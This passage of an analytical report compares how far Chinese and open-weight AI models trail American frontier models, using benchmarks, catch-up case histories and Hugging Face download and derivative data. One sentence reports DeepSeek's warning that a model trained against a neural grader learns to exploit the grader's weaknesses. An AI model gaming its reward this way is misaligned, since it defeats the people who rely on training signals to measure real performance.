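For DeepSeek V4 Pro alone, estimates of the lag behind American models range from two months to more than eight. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, the model was about level with American models two months older. AISI found it comparable on short hacking tasks to Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. CAISI used some tests that are not public and judged it similar to GPT-5, which was eight months older. The ECI scores are consistent with CAISI's judgment, at 149.24 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 150 for GPT-5. Compared with GPT-5.5, DeepSeek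 V4 Pro scored 90% against 96% on a well-known set of graduate-level science questions, but 44% against 78% on PortBench, a programming test that CAISI wrote and has kept private.

The same split appears across 17 benchmarks in 2026. Open models reached a given score 8 to 10 months after closed ones on the eight private benchmarks, and 4 to 6 months after on the nine public ones. Developers of open models probably prepare harder for public tests, or fail to remove all the questions from their training data. But part of the longer lag on private benchmarks may be artificial. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose versions sometimes work slightly worse, and closed developers have had access to parts of some private tests.

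In cyber, AISI's four-month estimate comes from 70 short tasks, and its seven-month estimate comes from a simulated attack on a company network, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5. AISI trusts the network result less because it has only a few such simulations. Epoch AI's later estimate is at the top of AISI's range. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models from most of 2025, so the gap narrowed. But it warned that this did not predict whether open models would match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

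All these figures apply to people who can run the largest open models. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated a lag of up to a year for models that fit on a consumer graphics card.

### Which developers lead and which follow

From September 2024 to the end of August 2026, 13 models set a new ECI record among reasoning models. OpenAI made ten of them, Google two and Anthropic one. No Chinese developer held the record in that time, and neither did Meta or xAI.

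The table shows how many months passed after each of three record scores before each developer released a model that scored at least as high. The calculation uses Epoch AI's September figures, which have no scores for ByteDance or for Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

| Developer | Level of o1 (December 2024) | Level of o3 (April 2025) | Level of GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 0 |
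| Anthropic | 5.1 | 7.3 | 4.1 |
| Moonshot | 10.6 | 9.4 | 7.1 |
| Alibaba | 7.2 | 10.1 | 7.7 |
| Meta | 15.7 | 11.7 | 7.8 |
| xAI | 6.7 | 10.1 | 8.0 |
| Google | 3.4 | 7.1 | 8.0 |
| DeepSeek | 9.4 | 12.3 | 8.0 |
| Z.ai | 12.2 | 11.7 | Not yet |
| MiniMax | 13.9 | 13.5 | Not yet |

Under this strict rule, a near miss doesn't count as catching up. Claude Opus 4.6 fell 0.09 points short of GPT-5.2 Pro in February 2026, and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell 0.46 short two weeks later. If those count as ties, Anthropic and Google both caught up in about two months. xAI's Grok 4 fell 0.15 points short of o3 in July 2025, and counting that as a tie would put xAI under three months behind instead of ten. The order of neighbouring developers in the table therefore means little. The larger moves, Moonshot's from seventh to third and Meta's from last to fifth, are more believable.

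ECI may also underrate Anthropic's models. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, a study from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.2 beat Claude Opus 4.5 on their own tests but was not better to use. They still credit Anthropic with starting the current era of AI agents, because Opus 4.5 was the first model that people found reliable enough for agent work.

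Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to late 2025. The lag ranged from 4 to 14 months, and the longest ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. Although nearly all the leading Chinese models were open-weight, the average lag was longer than the three months by which open models trailed closed ones in the October 2025 comparison. This is probably because the two analyses count ties differently and because Meta's Llama models led the open group for part of that time.

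The leading Chinese developer has changed several times. CAISI (2025) rated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model in November 2025, and by the following spring DeepSeek V4 Pro was the strongest Chinese model CAISI had tested. GLM-5.2 took the lead in June and Moonshot's K3 in July. These changes matter for counterfactual influence, because without Moonshot a Chinese model would still have reached the level of GPT-5.2 Pro 17 days later, when Alibaba released Qwen 3.8 Max. This assumes Alibaba took nothing from K3, which seems safe given how little time it had.

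### Where Kimi K3 stood

When K3 came out, some observers concluded that China had caught up, and Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that K3 had overturned the view that Chinese models trail by six to eight months, according to Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. But Moonshot AI, K3's developer, conceded in *Kimi K3* that the model's overall performance trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

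Much of the disagreement came from the choice of benchmarks. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) combines nine evaluations into an Intelligence Index, on which K3 scored 57, against 59 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60 for Fable 5, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. K3 therefore ranked above Claude Opus 4.8, which was 49 days older, and below Fable 5, which was 37 days older, so scaling01 gets a lag of only 1.2 to 1.6 months from this index. But agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the index's weight, and K3 was very good at those.

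The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that K3 leads a ranking of models by how much people like the web pages they build, with 1,679 points to Fable 5's 1,631. It also reports that K3 scores about 39% on the hardest maths problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models score close to 90%.

K3's hacking skills were also well short of the frontier. In a joint test, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) had K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two strongest American models completed it six and seven times. When the testers asked K3 to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, it never gained full control of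 the target. The best models did so with about 20 of the flaws.

ECI covers a wider range of skills, so its figure of 4.4 months is the better summary of general capability. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *On Kimi K3* that the model's preliminary ECI score lay exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. The September score is 1.8 points higher than scaling01's preliminary one, but it still falls between the same two OpenAI models. K3 was a strong release by a follower that was already improving at about that rate.

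### Does each catch-up take half as long?

Cloutier and colleagues argue that open models catch up twice as fast with each generation. They choose different benchmarks for each of three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and measure how long open models took to match the closed model that began the era. They get 8.5 months for reasoning and 4.8 months for agents. For early scaling they compare GPT-3.5 Turbo with Meta's Llama 3.1, a gap of roughly 17 months counting from GPT-3.5 Turbo's launch in March 2023.

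The halving disappears when ECI replaces their benchmarks and the starting models stay the same.

| Closed model | Months to match it, by Cloutier and colleagues | Months to match it, by ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | About 17 (Llama 3.1 405B) | About 5 (Llama 2 70B) |
| o1-preview | 8.5 (DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version) | 4.3 (DeepSeek-R1, original version) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 (Kimi K2.6) | 4.4 (GLM-5.1) |

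The early ECI scores are rough, with 90% intervals about 12 points wide for both GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2, so the five-month lag is weak evidence. If the early era starts with GPT-4 instead, the lag by ECI is 16 months, which would mean that the lag fell steeply once and then stayed the same. The choice of model also matters for the agent era. GPT-5.2 was OpenAI's flagship when that era began, and open models took six months to match it by Cloutier and colleagues' scores and seven by ECI.

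Three intervals are very little evidence for a law, especially when the choice of starting models is debatable. Epoch AI's averages rose slightly instead, from three months to four. If the interval halved again, the next catch-up would take about 2.4 months, less than the three or so that a follower might need just to train its model. Followers seem to be faster than they were in the days of GPT-4, but there is no good evidence that they keep getting faster at a steady rate.

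Matching the first model of an era also means less if the leaders have since released better ones. Kimi K2.6, which Cloutier and colleagues credit with matching Opus 4.5, came out on 20 April 2026. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scores 10.7 ECI points higher.

### What release dates leave out

Release dates cannot show whether developers copied others or worked independently, as was also true of the models that followed o1. Moonshot, Alibaba, Meta, xAI, Google and DeepSeek all passed the level of GPT-5.2 Pro between 16 July and 13 August 2026. Four weeks is too short for any of them to have built its model on another's release from that period, but they may all have learned from OpenAI or Anthropic, or from one another's earlier work.

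Tuning to benchmarks makes followers look closer than they are. A developer can build practice tasks that closely resemble a public test, which raises its model's score more than its usefulness. K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on the benchmarks Cloutier and colleagues selected, but they still preferred Fable 5 for their daily work. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better software around the model, but largely to the limits of benchmarks. ECI has the same problem because it draws on many of the same public tests, and Epoch AI accepts that its estimate may therefore understate the true gap.

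Another part of the lead is in models that have not been released. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and scaling01 puts its ECI at about 161. No publicly available model reached that level until GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April. Delays can be much longer. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4 after finishing its training. Followers also hold models back, so only the difference between their delay and the leader's affects the lag. scaling01 suggests that longer safety testing in America could add about a month to the true gap. Closed models released in November 2026 may have widened the gap again.

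## Case histories of how rivals caught up

A close look at how one rival caught up can sometimes distinguish copying from work already under way, which release dates can't do. This requires knowing what the follower got from the leader, what it worked out alone, and whose absence would have slowed it most. The records are good enough to try this for three cases, in which rivals caught up with OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, and OpenAI's o1.

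### GPT-3, 2020 to 2022

In May 2020 OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. The paper gave the design and training settings, but OpenAI did not release the weights or training code. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, by Ben Cottier, traces what happened next, drawing on about 500 hours of research and help from some 30 experts. By September 2022 he had found twelve later models of the same type that used at least a third as much computing power as GPT-3. The table shows nine of them.

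| Model | Developer | Made public | Access to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyperClova | Naver (South Korea) | May 2021 | None |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs (Israel) | August 2021 | None |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur (China) | October 2021 | None |
| Gopher | DeepMind (UK) | December 2021 | None |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu (China) | December 2021 | None |
| PaLM | Google (US) | April 2022 | None |
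| OPT-175B | Meta (US) | May 2022 | Researchers, on approval |
| BLOOM | BigScience (international) | July 2022 | Anyone |
| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI (China) | August 2022 | On application |

DeepMind caught up with GPT-3 much faster than it appears from the table. Gopher finished training in December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, and was the better model. DeepMind kept it secret for a year, so the gap between publications was 19 months.

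A lack of money for computing power held back most of the others. Cottier estimates that GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million, and that experiments and failed runs brought the total to $49 million. Two years later, Meta spent only about $6 million in all on OPT-175B, mainly because newer Nvidia chips were up to six times as efficient. Even then, a typical project of this kind spent about 16 times as much on computing as on salaries.

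Engineering skill came second, and a team could partly make up for a lack of it with money. Cottier's simple cost model comes down to this:

budget = Q × P × K × D / U

Q is the number of operations in the final run, and P is the list price of renting a chip for one operation. K is the project's total computing, including failed attempts, as a multiple of the final run. D is the fraction of the list price that the developer pays, and U is the fraction of the chips' top speed that its engineers achieve.

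For GPT-3 on 2022 chips, Q × P is about $0.8 million. A top laboratory with its own chips might have K = 2, D = 0.3 and U = 0.5, and pay about $1 million. A less experienced team that rents chips might have K = 5, D = 0.63 and U = 0.3, and pay $8.6 million for the same model. Cottier considers these figures accurate only to within a factor of two, but the two teams' costs differ by more than that.

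EleutherAI, a collective of independent researchers, tried to catch up with GPT-3 using published knowledge and borrowed chips. It took its training settings from the GPT-3 paper and assembled its own dataset without funding. CoreWeave, a cloud company, lent it chips for free, but too few, so the 20-billion-parameter model EleutherAI released in February 2022 was weaker than GPT-3. Cottier thinks published training code would have saved EleutherAI about two months, but Meta only two weeks.

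DeepMind and Google already had the chips, data and engineers to build a model like GPT-3, but Cottier thinks they had not realised how useful it would be, or how predictably models improve with size. Geoffrey Irving, a senior author of the Gopher paper, told him that DeepMind had already begun to build larger language models, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Cottier's best guess is that GPT-3 sped up both laboratories by six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months.

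Intermediaries mattered more for developers further behind the leaders. Nvidia had published Megatron-LM, free software for splitting a training run across many chips, and Meta, AI21 Labs, EleutherAI and BigScience all used it. French state agencies paid for about €3 million of computing for BigScience's BLOOM model. In what Cottier calls a diffusion cascade, tools, datasets and smaller models spread first and make it easier to reproduce a large model that is still closed.

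Meta was the first to give outside researchers the weights of a model in GPT-3's class, OPT-175B, but this probably made little difference because BLOOM came out two months later with fewer restrictions. It is also doubtful that OPT-175B fully matched GPT-3. It scored about 2% lower across 14 benchmarks, which was at Cottier's limit for a successful replication, and when a reader challenged his verdict, Cottier conceded that he had missed important evidence. The 23 months between GPT-3 and OPT-175B may therefore understate how long it took for an open model to match GPT-3.

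### AlphaFold 2, 2020 to 2021

DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in CASP14, a 2020 contest to predict the shapes of proteins from their amino-acid sequences. It won easily and explained its approach in a half-hour talk, but gave no sign of when other scientists would get the method. David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, whose entry had come second, tried to rebuild it from the talk.

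Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, list the five ideas that DeepMind had disclosed:

- Start from the raw sequences of related proteins, not from statistics computed from them.
- Use attention, a mechanism that lets a network relate distant parts of a sequence to each other.
- Pass information back and forth between the sequence and a map of distances within the protein.
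- Refine the three-dimensional positions of the atoms directly.
- Train the whole network together, from the input sequence to the final structure.

The laboratory didn't learn from the talk how to fit these together, so it built and tested many combinations. A version with two tracks, one for the sequence and one for the distance map, clearly outperformed the laboratory's earlier software. The researchers then added a third track for three-dimensional coordinates, which exchanged information with the other two throughout, whereas AlphaFold 2 worked on coordinates only after finishing with the sequence and the map. The three-track network, RoseTTAFold, was the best they tested.

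RoseTTAFold did not fully catch up with AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI estimates that its average score on the contest's proteins was about 80 out of 100, compared with 90 for AlphaFold 2. Baek and colleagues suspect that this was partly because their hardware's limited memory restricted the size of the network. But once it had found related sequences, a version of RoseTTAFold needed only about ten minutes on a gaming graphics card, while DeepMind had reported using several processors for days on a single prediction. RoseTTAFold also helped crystallographers solve four structures that they could not solve with earlier methods.

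The University of Washington had "largely recreated" DeepMind's performance, according to UW Medicine's *Accurate protein structure prediction now accessible to all*, and that seems fair. The university's team had five ideas and proof that they worked, and it worked out the rest itself. Everyone at the conference heard the same talk, but the team that came closest to matching DeepMind had been the runner-up. Cohen and Levinthal's account of absorptive capacity would predict this, since it holds that organizations with more prior knowledge of a field are better able to use outside ideas.

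Scientists could use RoseTTAFold from June 2021. DeepMind published its own method and code on 15 July, the same day Baker's paper appeared. Baker's laboratory brought access forward by only about a month if DeepMind would have published then anyway, but by more if competition made DeepMind publish sooner. The dates alone don't show which is true.

### From o1 to R1, 2024 to 2025

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) showed competitors that the company had used large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward. This training improved the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Accuracy kept rising with more training and with more time spent reasoning. On AIME, a hard maths exam for American school students, o1 solved 74% of the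 problems, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o solved 12%.

In the announcement, OpenAI did not name the algorithm, describe the training problems or explain how it had graded the answers. It also hid the raw chain of thought from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

Outsiders had to guess at the rest. *O1 Replication Journey* (2024), a progress report from October, used tree search, in which a program explores many branching attempts at a solution. The researchers selected paths that included mistakes and corrections, then trained a model to imitate them. They said they had too little information and too few resources to aim for o1's level. A month later, in *O1 Replication Journey -- Part 2* (2024), the same team described distillation as a cheaper and more reliable way to collect long chains of thought.

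DeepSeek's method, which it published in January 2025, was much simpler. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company started from its own V3 base model and used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that its researchers had introduced in February 2024, before o1 existed. At each training step the model gets 32 questions and writes 16 answers to each. Fixed rules then reward an answer if the final result is correct, or if the code passes its tests, and if it follows the required format. GRPO compares each answer with the others to the same question:

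A(i) = (r(i) − mean) / standard deviation

Here r(i) is the reward for answer i, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the 16 rewards. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0, each correct answer has an advantage A of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, and it limits how much any one update can change the model.

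The first result, R1-Zero, had no worked solutions to imitate at this stage, and its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. But it tended to mix English and Chinese in its reasoning. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* that DeepSeek fixed this with a few thousand example conversations and further rounds of training, and that the finished R1 scored 79.8% on AIME. Training R1 cost $294,000 on top of about $6 million for the base model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

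R1 passed the AIME score in OpenAI's announcement within about four months. On the broader ECI scale, DeepSeek took more than nine months to match the version of o1 that OpenAI released in December. DeepSeek got at least the research direction from OpenAI, along with evidence that it worked, but used its own algorithm and base model.

DeepSeek released the weights of R1 and R1-Zero, some smaller models distilled from R1, and many exact training settings. It also warned that when a second neural network grades the reasoning, the model learns to exploit the grader's weaknesses. That warning could save others a failed experiment. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist quoted in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, said DeepSeek "basically showed its hand".

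DeepSeek did not release the full training data and code for R1, so other researchers tried to reproduce them. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) surveys their replications, which reached comparable performance with similar training procedures and open data. The researchers built on DeepSeek's work because OpenAI had published too little to build on.

The largest closed developers may not have needed DeepSeek. An Epoch AI researcher heard secondhand that Anthropic had reimplemented reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement, and found the claim plausible. In the spring of 2025, Google and Anthropic released models at the level of the December 2024 version of o1. They could have used DeepSeek's paper, but they had probably started work on the models before it came out.

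Outsiders could also have learned the method from Moonshot, which published a report on a similar recipe for its Kimi k1.5 model in the same week but did not release the weights. Had DeepSeek published nothing, other researchers would still have had a good description of how to train a reasoning model, but not a strong reasoning model to download and study.

### How a demonstration speeds others up

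In all three cases, competitors learned that something worked before they had a full account of how to do it. This alone can save a lot of time. For example, a laboratory might have ten promising ideas, only one of which will work, and enough chips to test one a month. It would need 5.5 months on average to find the right one, but only one month if a competitor's announcement revealed which idea works.

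A demonstration also changes how researchers interpret failure. Suppose they think an idea has a 10% chance of being sound, and that a first attempt at a sound idea fails half the time because of bugs. After one failure, they should lower their estimate to about 5%, and many would give up. If another laboratory has already made the idea work, the same failure suggests a bug, so they keep looking for it.

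Managers respond to demonstrations too, as Irving's remark about GPT-3 suggests. OpenAI published the argument for scaling up language models in January 2020, so competitors could have read it four months before GPT-3 came out.

A product can attract more attention than the paper describing it. OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper without its usual blog post, and for six weeks Google searches for the model stayed at 1 to 2% of their later peak. Searches rose sharply in mid-July, when early users of the paid service showed the model writing working software. Cottier ranks publicity first among the factors that sped up the developers who followed OpenAI, ahead of donated computing power and free software. But he can't tell whether DeepMind and Google were reacting to the public excitement, the paper or private information.

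If a demonstration matters this much, a developer that launches a product but hides the method mainly slows competitors that lack the skill or chips to work it out. To slow the strongest competitors, it would also have to delay the launch. Cottier estimates that OpenAI could have published the GPT-3 paper four months earlier, and DeepMind the Gopher paper nine months earlier. He thinks both delays significantly slowed the spread of capabilities.

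### How typical the cases are

Case histories are good evidence of how rivals caught up. We know, for example, that Baker's laboratory worked from a talk, not from DeepMind's code. But most case histories cover famous breakthroughs that somebody managed to match. Failures get less attention, and failed secret projects would leave no trace. One failure was PanGu-alpha, a 2021 model from Huawei and its partners. It had more parameters than GPT-3 but used only about a sixth of the training computation, and it fell well short of GPT-3.

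The o1 case may also make catching up look easier than it usually is. Epoch AI considers reasoning a much larger efficiency gain than most innovations, and DeepSeek could add it cheaply to a base model it already had. An advance that requires a far larger base model would probably spread more slowly, as GPT-3 did.

The counterfactual estimates are weaker still. Cottier thinks that without OpenAI's papers, another developer would have taken six more months to reach GPT-3's level, but his interval again runs from 1 to 18 months, which is too wide to show whether secrecy delays rivals by a month or a year. He says many of his main conclusions rest more on logical argument and intuition than on hard evidence.

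### Do Chinese developers mostly follow?

The evidence that American companies make the major advances first is fairly strong. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Google developed modern language models, the scaling laws that predict how they improve with size, and reasoning models. When Baidu and Inspur built Chinese-language models like GPT-3, OpenAI had already shown that the approach worked. Epoch AI suggests that American companies lead because testing new ideas takes a lot of computing power and because they can pay more for the best researchers. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

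The best counter-examples come from DeepSeek. Epoch AI credits it with GRPO and with multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs to process long text. A shortage of chips can encourage such work, because a developer with small training runs loses less when a risky idea fails. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth as much computation to train as o1, though its figure for o1 is speculative. DeepSeek also led in releasing open models, and Baidu cited its example when it turned to them.

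Developers outside China have also followed rivals. Google, Meta and Anthropic all followed OpenAI in one or both of the language-model cases, and with AlphaFold 2 the leader was in London and the follower in Seattle. On this evidence, Chinese developers have mostly followed others in deciding what to build, and have been more original in finding cheaper ways to build it. Their cheaper methods may have helped more developers than the original products did, because DeepSeek published them. But American companies can use the published methods too, so they do little to close the gap between Chinese and American developers.

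It is less clear that a chip shortage explains why the big ideas came from elsewhere. Epoch AI concedes that inventing them may not have required much computing power. R1's $294,000 training cost is weak evidence for this, because DeepSeek already knew from o1 that the approach could work, and repeating a success usually costs less than achieving it first.

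## Records of open models: downloads and descendants

Only a handful of catch-ups are well documented, but open-weight models have left a much larger record. Hugging Face keeps data on more than 2.5 million models, including how often people download each one and, if the uploader declared it, which model it descends from. This is mainly evidence about relays and shows little about Anthropic and OpenAI, whose best models are closed.

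### What Hugging Face records

According to Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, the site measures a model's downloads by counting requests for certain files, such as the configuration file, so that fetching a large model made up of many files doesn't count many times. The public figure for each model covers the previous 30 days and includes requests from automated software. A test program that fetches a model every night adds about 30 downloads a month, while a company that fetches it once and serves it to a million customers adds one.

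The record of descent comes from tags. Someone who uploads an altered model can add a tag that names the base model. Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, used these tags to build a lineage network, a graph that links each derivative model to its parent or parents. They collected 2,556,240 records as of 3 February 2026 and searched other fields when a model had no tag. Each link has one of four types:

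- Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new data and changes its weights.
- An adapter is a small trainable module that someone adds to a model without changing the model's own weights.
- Quantization stores the weights less precisely, so that the model needs less memory.
- Merging combines the weights of several models without further training.

For example, Alibaba made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by fine-tuning its own Qwen2.5-7B, and a user called bartowski then published a quantized version of the Instruct model. The network has one link from bartowski's model to Instruct and another from Instruct to Qwen2.5-7B.

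Wei and colleagues found a usable parent for 750,495 models, or 29% of the total. The other 71% include models trained from scratch and models whose uploaders didn't declare a parent, and the records don't show which are which.

### Downloads move away from American companies

For *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) used Hugging Face's internal logs from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download of a model per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads. This left 851,000 models that together had 2.2 billion downloads, or 97.6% of all downloads on the site.

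For most of its results, *Economies of Open Intelligence* also excludes downloads of models more than a year old, because outdated software keeps fetching old models that few people still use. For example, the automated tests for vLLM, a program that runs language models, fetch OPT-125M, a tiny relative of Meta's OPT-175B. A revised version of the paper reports that the main trends also hold with a six-month limit. With no limit, old search and classification models make up much more of the total.

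Until late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40 to 60% of open model downloads. Then Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, was released, and thousands of hobbyists began to publish their own versions of it. The share of downloads from developers outside the top 20 rose from about 20% to more than half. Companies' share of downloads fell from 69% in the years up to 2022 to 37% in 2025, while the share of individual users with no stated affiliation rose from 17% to 39%.

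In 2025 downloads began to concentrate again, this time around Chinese companies. Chinese organisations accounted for 17.1% of downloads of models released between August 2024 and August 2025, and American organisations for 15.8%. DeepSeek had 9.6% and Alibaba's Qwen 4.6%.

The most downloaded publisher that year was lmstudio-community, with 16.4% of downloads. It repackages other people's models to run on personal computers and did not train any base models itself. Together with two similar groups, comfy and mlx-community, it had over 22%. These groups originate very little, but collectively they may matter a good deal because they make models usable for people without expensive hardware. Losing any one of them would probably cause little delay, since quantizing a model takes little computing power and many people know how to do it.

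*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) followed a much smaller set, about 1,500 of the main language models released since ChatGPT. It left out image generators and search components, so its figures are more relevant to frontier capability. Europe led at first because of two models from the French company Mistral, but Meta's Llama 3 put the United States ahead in 2024. Total downloads of Chinese models passed those of American ones in late July 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, American models 723 million and European models 163 million. Qwen accounted for 942 million of the Chinese downloads, and Llama for 476 million of the American ones.

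The overtaking coincides with a change in Lambert and Brand's method. Up to July 2025 they used data from Hugging Face and removed unexplained spikes. From August they used their own daily counts without removing spikes. The gap later grew from 23 million to 428 million, and some of that growth could therefore be automated traffic.

The two studies also differ on which Chinese developer's models are downloaded most. DeepSeek had twice Qwen's share in the internal logs, but in Lambert and Brand's data Qwen had reached 942 million downloads by March 2026, while DeepSeek had only 128 million in January. The studies cover different periods, and the excitement over DeepSeek's R1 came in the middle of the earlier one. Repeat downloads are probably the larger reason for the difference, because automated systems fetch small models especially often and most of Qwen's downloads are of small models.

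### Why China has 17% in one count and 44% in another

The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reported that over 44% of downloads of popular new models came from China. It cited the same study by Longpre and colleagues that put China at 17.1%. The higher figure seems to come from the study's online dashboard, which uses Hugging Face's public counts instead of the internal logs. The two figures are also shares of very different totals.

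| Count | China | United States | Publishers with no country | China's share when these are left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues, models from August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% | 57.6% | 40% |
| The Decoder, models in their first year, 2025 | 44.2% | 27.9% | 21.1% | 56% |
| Lambert and Brand, main language models, total to March 2026 | 56% | 35% | Not counted | 56% |

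The publishers with no country are individual users and international online groups. They make up more than half of the total in the internal logs but only about a fifth on the dashboard. Excluding them from both brings the Chinese shares closer together, to 40% and 56%.

Repeat downloads probably explain most of the remaining difference. The dashboard counts about 6.1 billion downloads for 2025, nearly three times the five-year total in the internal logs. Automated systems are more likely to download a company's language model every night than a hobbyist's image style, so counting repeats raises the share of downloads attributed to companies, and therefore to countries. Hugging Face (2026), in its review of the year to March, puts China's share at 41%.

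China is ahead of the United States in all of these counts, so the conclusion that it has overtaken the United States is well supported. The size of its lead is much less certain. China has 8% more downloads than the United States if each user is counted only once a day, and nearly 60% more in the raw counts.

Even the 17.1% may understate how much people use Chinese models. If lmstudio-community repackages a Qwen model, the downloads count towards an online group, not China. Longpre and colleagues sometimes correct for this by tracing a model's declared parents back to the original model and crediting its developer. The American share also falls over time by that method, and the Chinese share rises.

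### Small models dominate the counts

Download totals mostly measure the popularity of small models, which are far from the frontier. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about 75% of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked. Six small Qwen3 models were downloaded 32.9 million times in February 2026, about as many as all the models from Z.ai, MiniMax, Mistral, Moonshot, Nvidia and OpenAI combined. Among models with more than 250 billion parameters, however, DeepSeek had 47% of downloads to date.

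The problem is worse when the count includes every kind of model. Friedman found that text generators had only 17.6% of the downloads among the 3,000 most downloaded models in July 2026. The top model, which compares the meaning of sentences, had 255 million downloads in 30 days. The only text generator in the top ten was Qwen3-0.6B, which has about 1/4,700 as many parameters as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Such models are useful but do little to spread the most advanced capabilities.

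Lambert and Brand's Relative Adoption Metric (RAM) corrects for size by comparing a model with others in its size class at the same age:

RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) / C(b, t)

A model's score is D/C, where D is the number of downloads model m has t days after release, and C is the tenth-highest number at that age among the leading models in size class b. Qwen3.5-4B had 2.4 million downloads after 30 days. The tenth-highest count in its class at that age was 500,000, so it scored 4.8.

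| Large model | Developer | RAM | Days after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | OpenAI | 20.3 | 180 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | Nvidia | 11.0 | 60 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | 9.6 | 90 |
| GLM-5 | Z.ai | 7.4 | 90 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Alibaba | 5.9 | 90 |
| MiniMax M2.1 | MiniMax | 0.8 | 90 |

American models do much better by this measure than in the totals, and Qwen no longer stands out. But a high score can also reflect weak competition. By May 2026 GPT-OSS 120B had 37.8 million downloads, while the runner-up in its size class, an older Mistral model, had 6.1 million. DeepSeek's V3.2 scored below 1 throughout the period that Lambert and Brand tracked it. DeepSeek still leads the largest size class overall, but that lead comes mostly from R1 and V3.

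### Whose models others build on

Derivatives are better evidence of reuse than downloads, because making one requires someone to work with the weights. For the main models in their study, Lambert and Brand counted new derivatives each month, excluding repackaged copies and anything with five downloads or fewer. Mistral's share of these derivatives peaked at 57% in December 2023 and Meta's at 44% in August 2024. Qwen's rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, by which time Meta's had fallen to 11%.

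The 69% figure covers only the month in which Alibaba launched Qwen3.5. From May 2025 onwards, Qwen's share was at least 40% and grew slowly. Lambert and Brand also date Qwen's lead in derivatives to June 2024, but they attribute most of that month's spike to spam and describe Meta as the leader in the second half of the year. Early 2025 is a safer date, since The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* describes a Stanford University analysis in which Alibaba and DeepSeek dominated new fine-tuned models from January 2025. By September, 63% of new fine-tuned models were based on Chinese models.

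Hugging Face had counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models by March 2026, and more than 200,000 when it included every model with a Qwen tag. By either count, Alibaba had more derivatives than Google and Meta combined.

Most of this work builds on a few models. In the network that Wei and colleagues built, the number of direct derivatives per model roughly follows a power law with an exponent of 1.92, so models with 1,000 derivatives are about 83 times rarer than models with 100.

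Counts of derivatives are biased towards small models, since a hobbyist can fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model on a single graphics card but not a 671-billion-parameter model such as R1. A weekend experiment also counts the same as a commercial product. DeepSeek has few derivatives relative to its fame, although people use its large models heavily through paid services.

### Most descent is direct

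A base model might have 1,000 descendants because 1,000 people modified the original, or because each person modified the previous person's version. In the first case, the original developer is the only one who matters for spreading the model's capabilities, whereas in the second, everyone in the chain passes them on to those further down.

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, distinguished the two cases using structural virality, a measure that other researchers had devised for posts on social networks. It is the average number of links between two members of a family tree:

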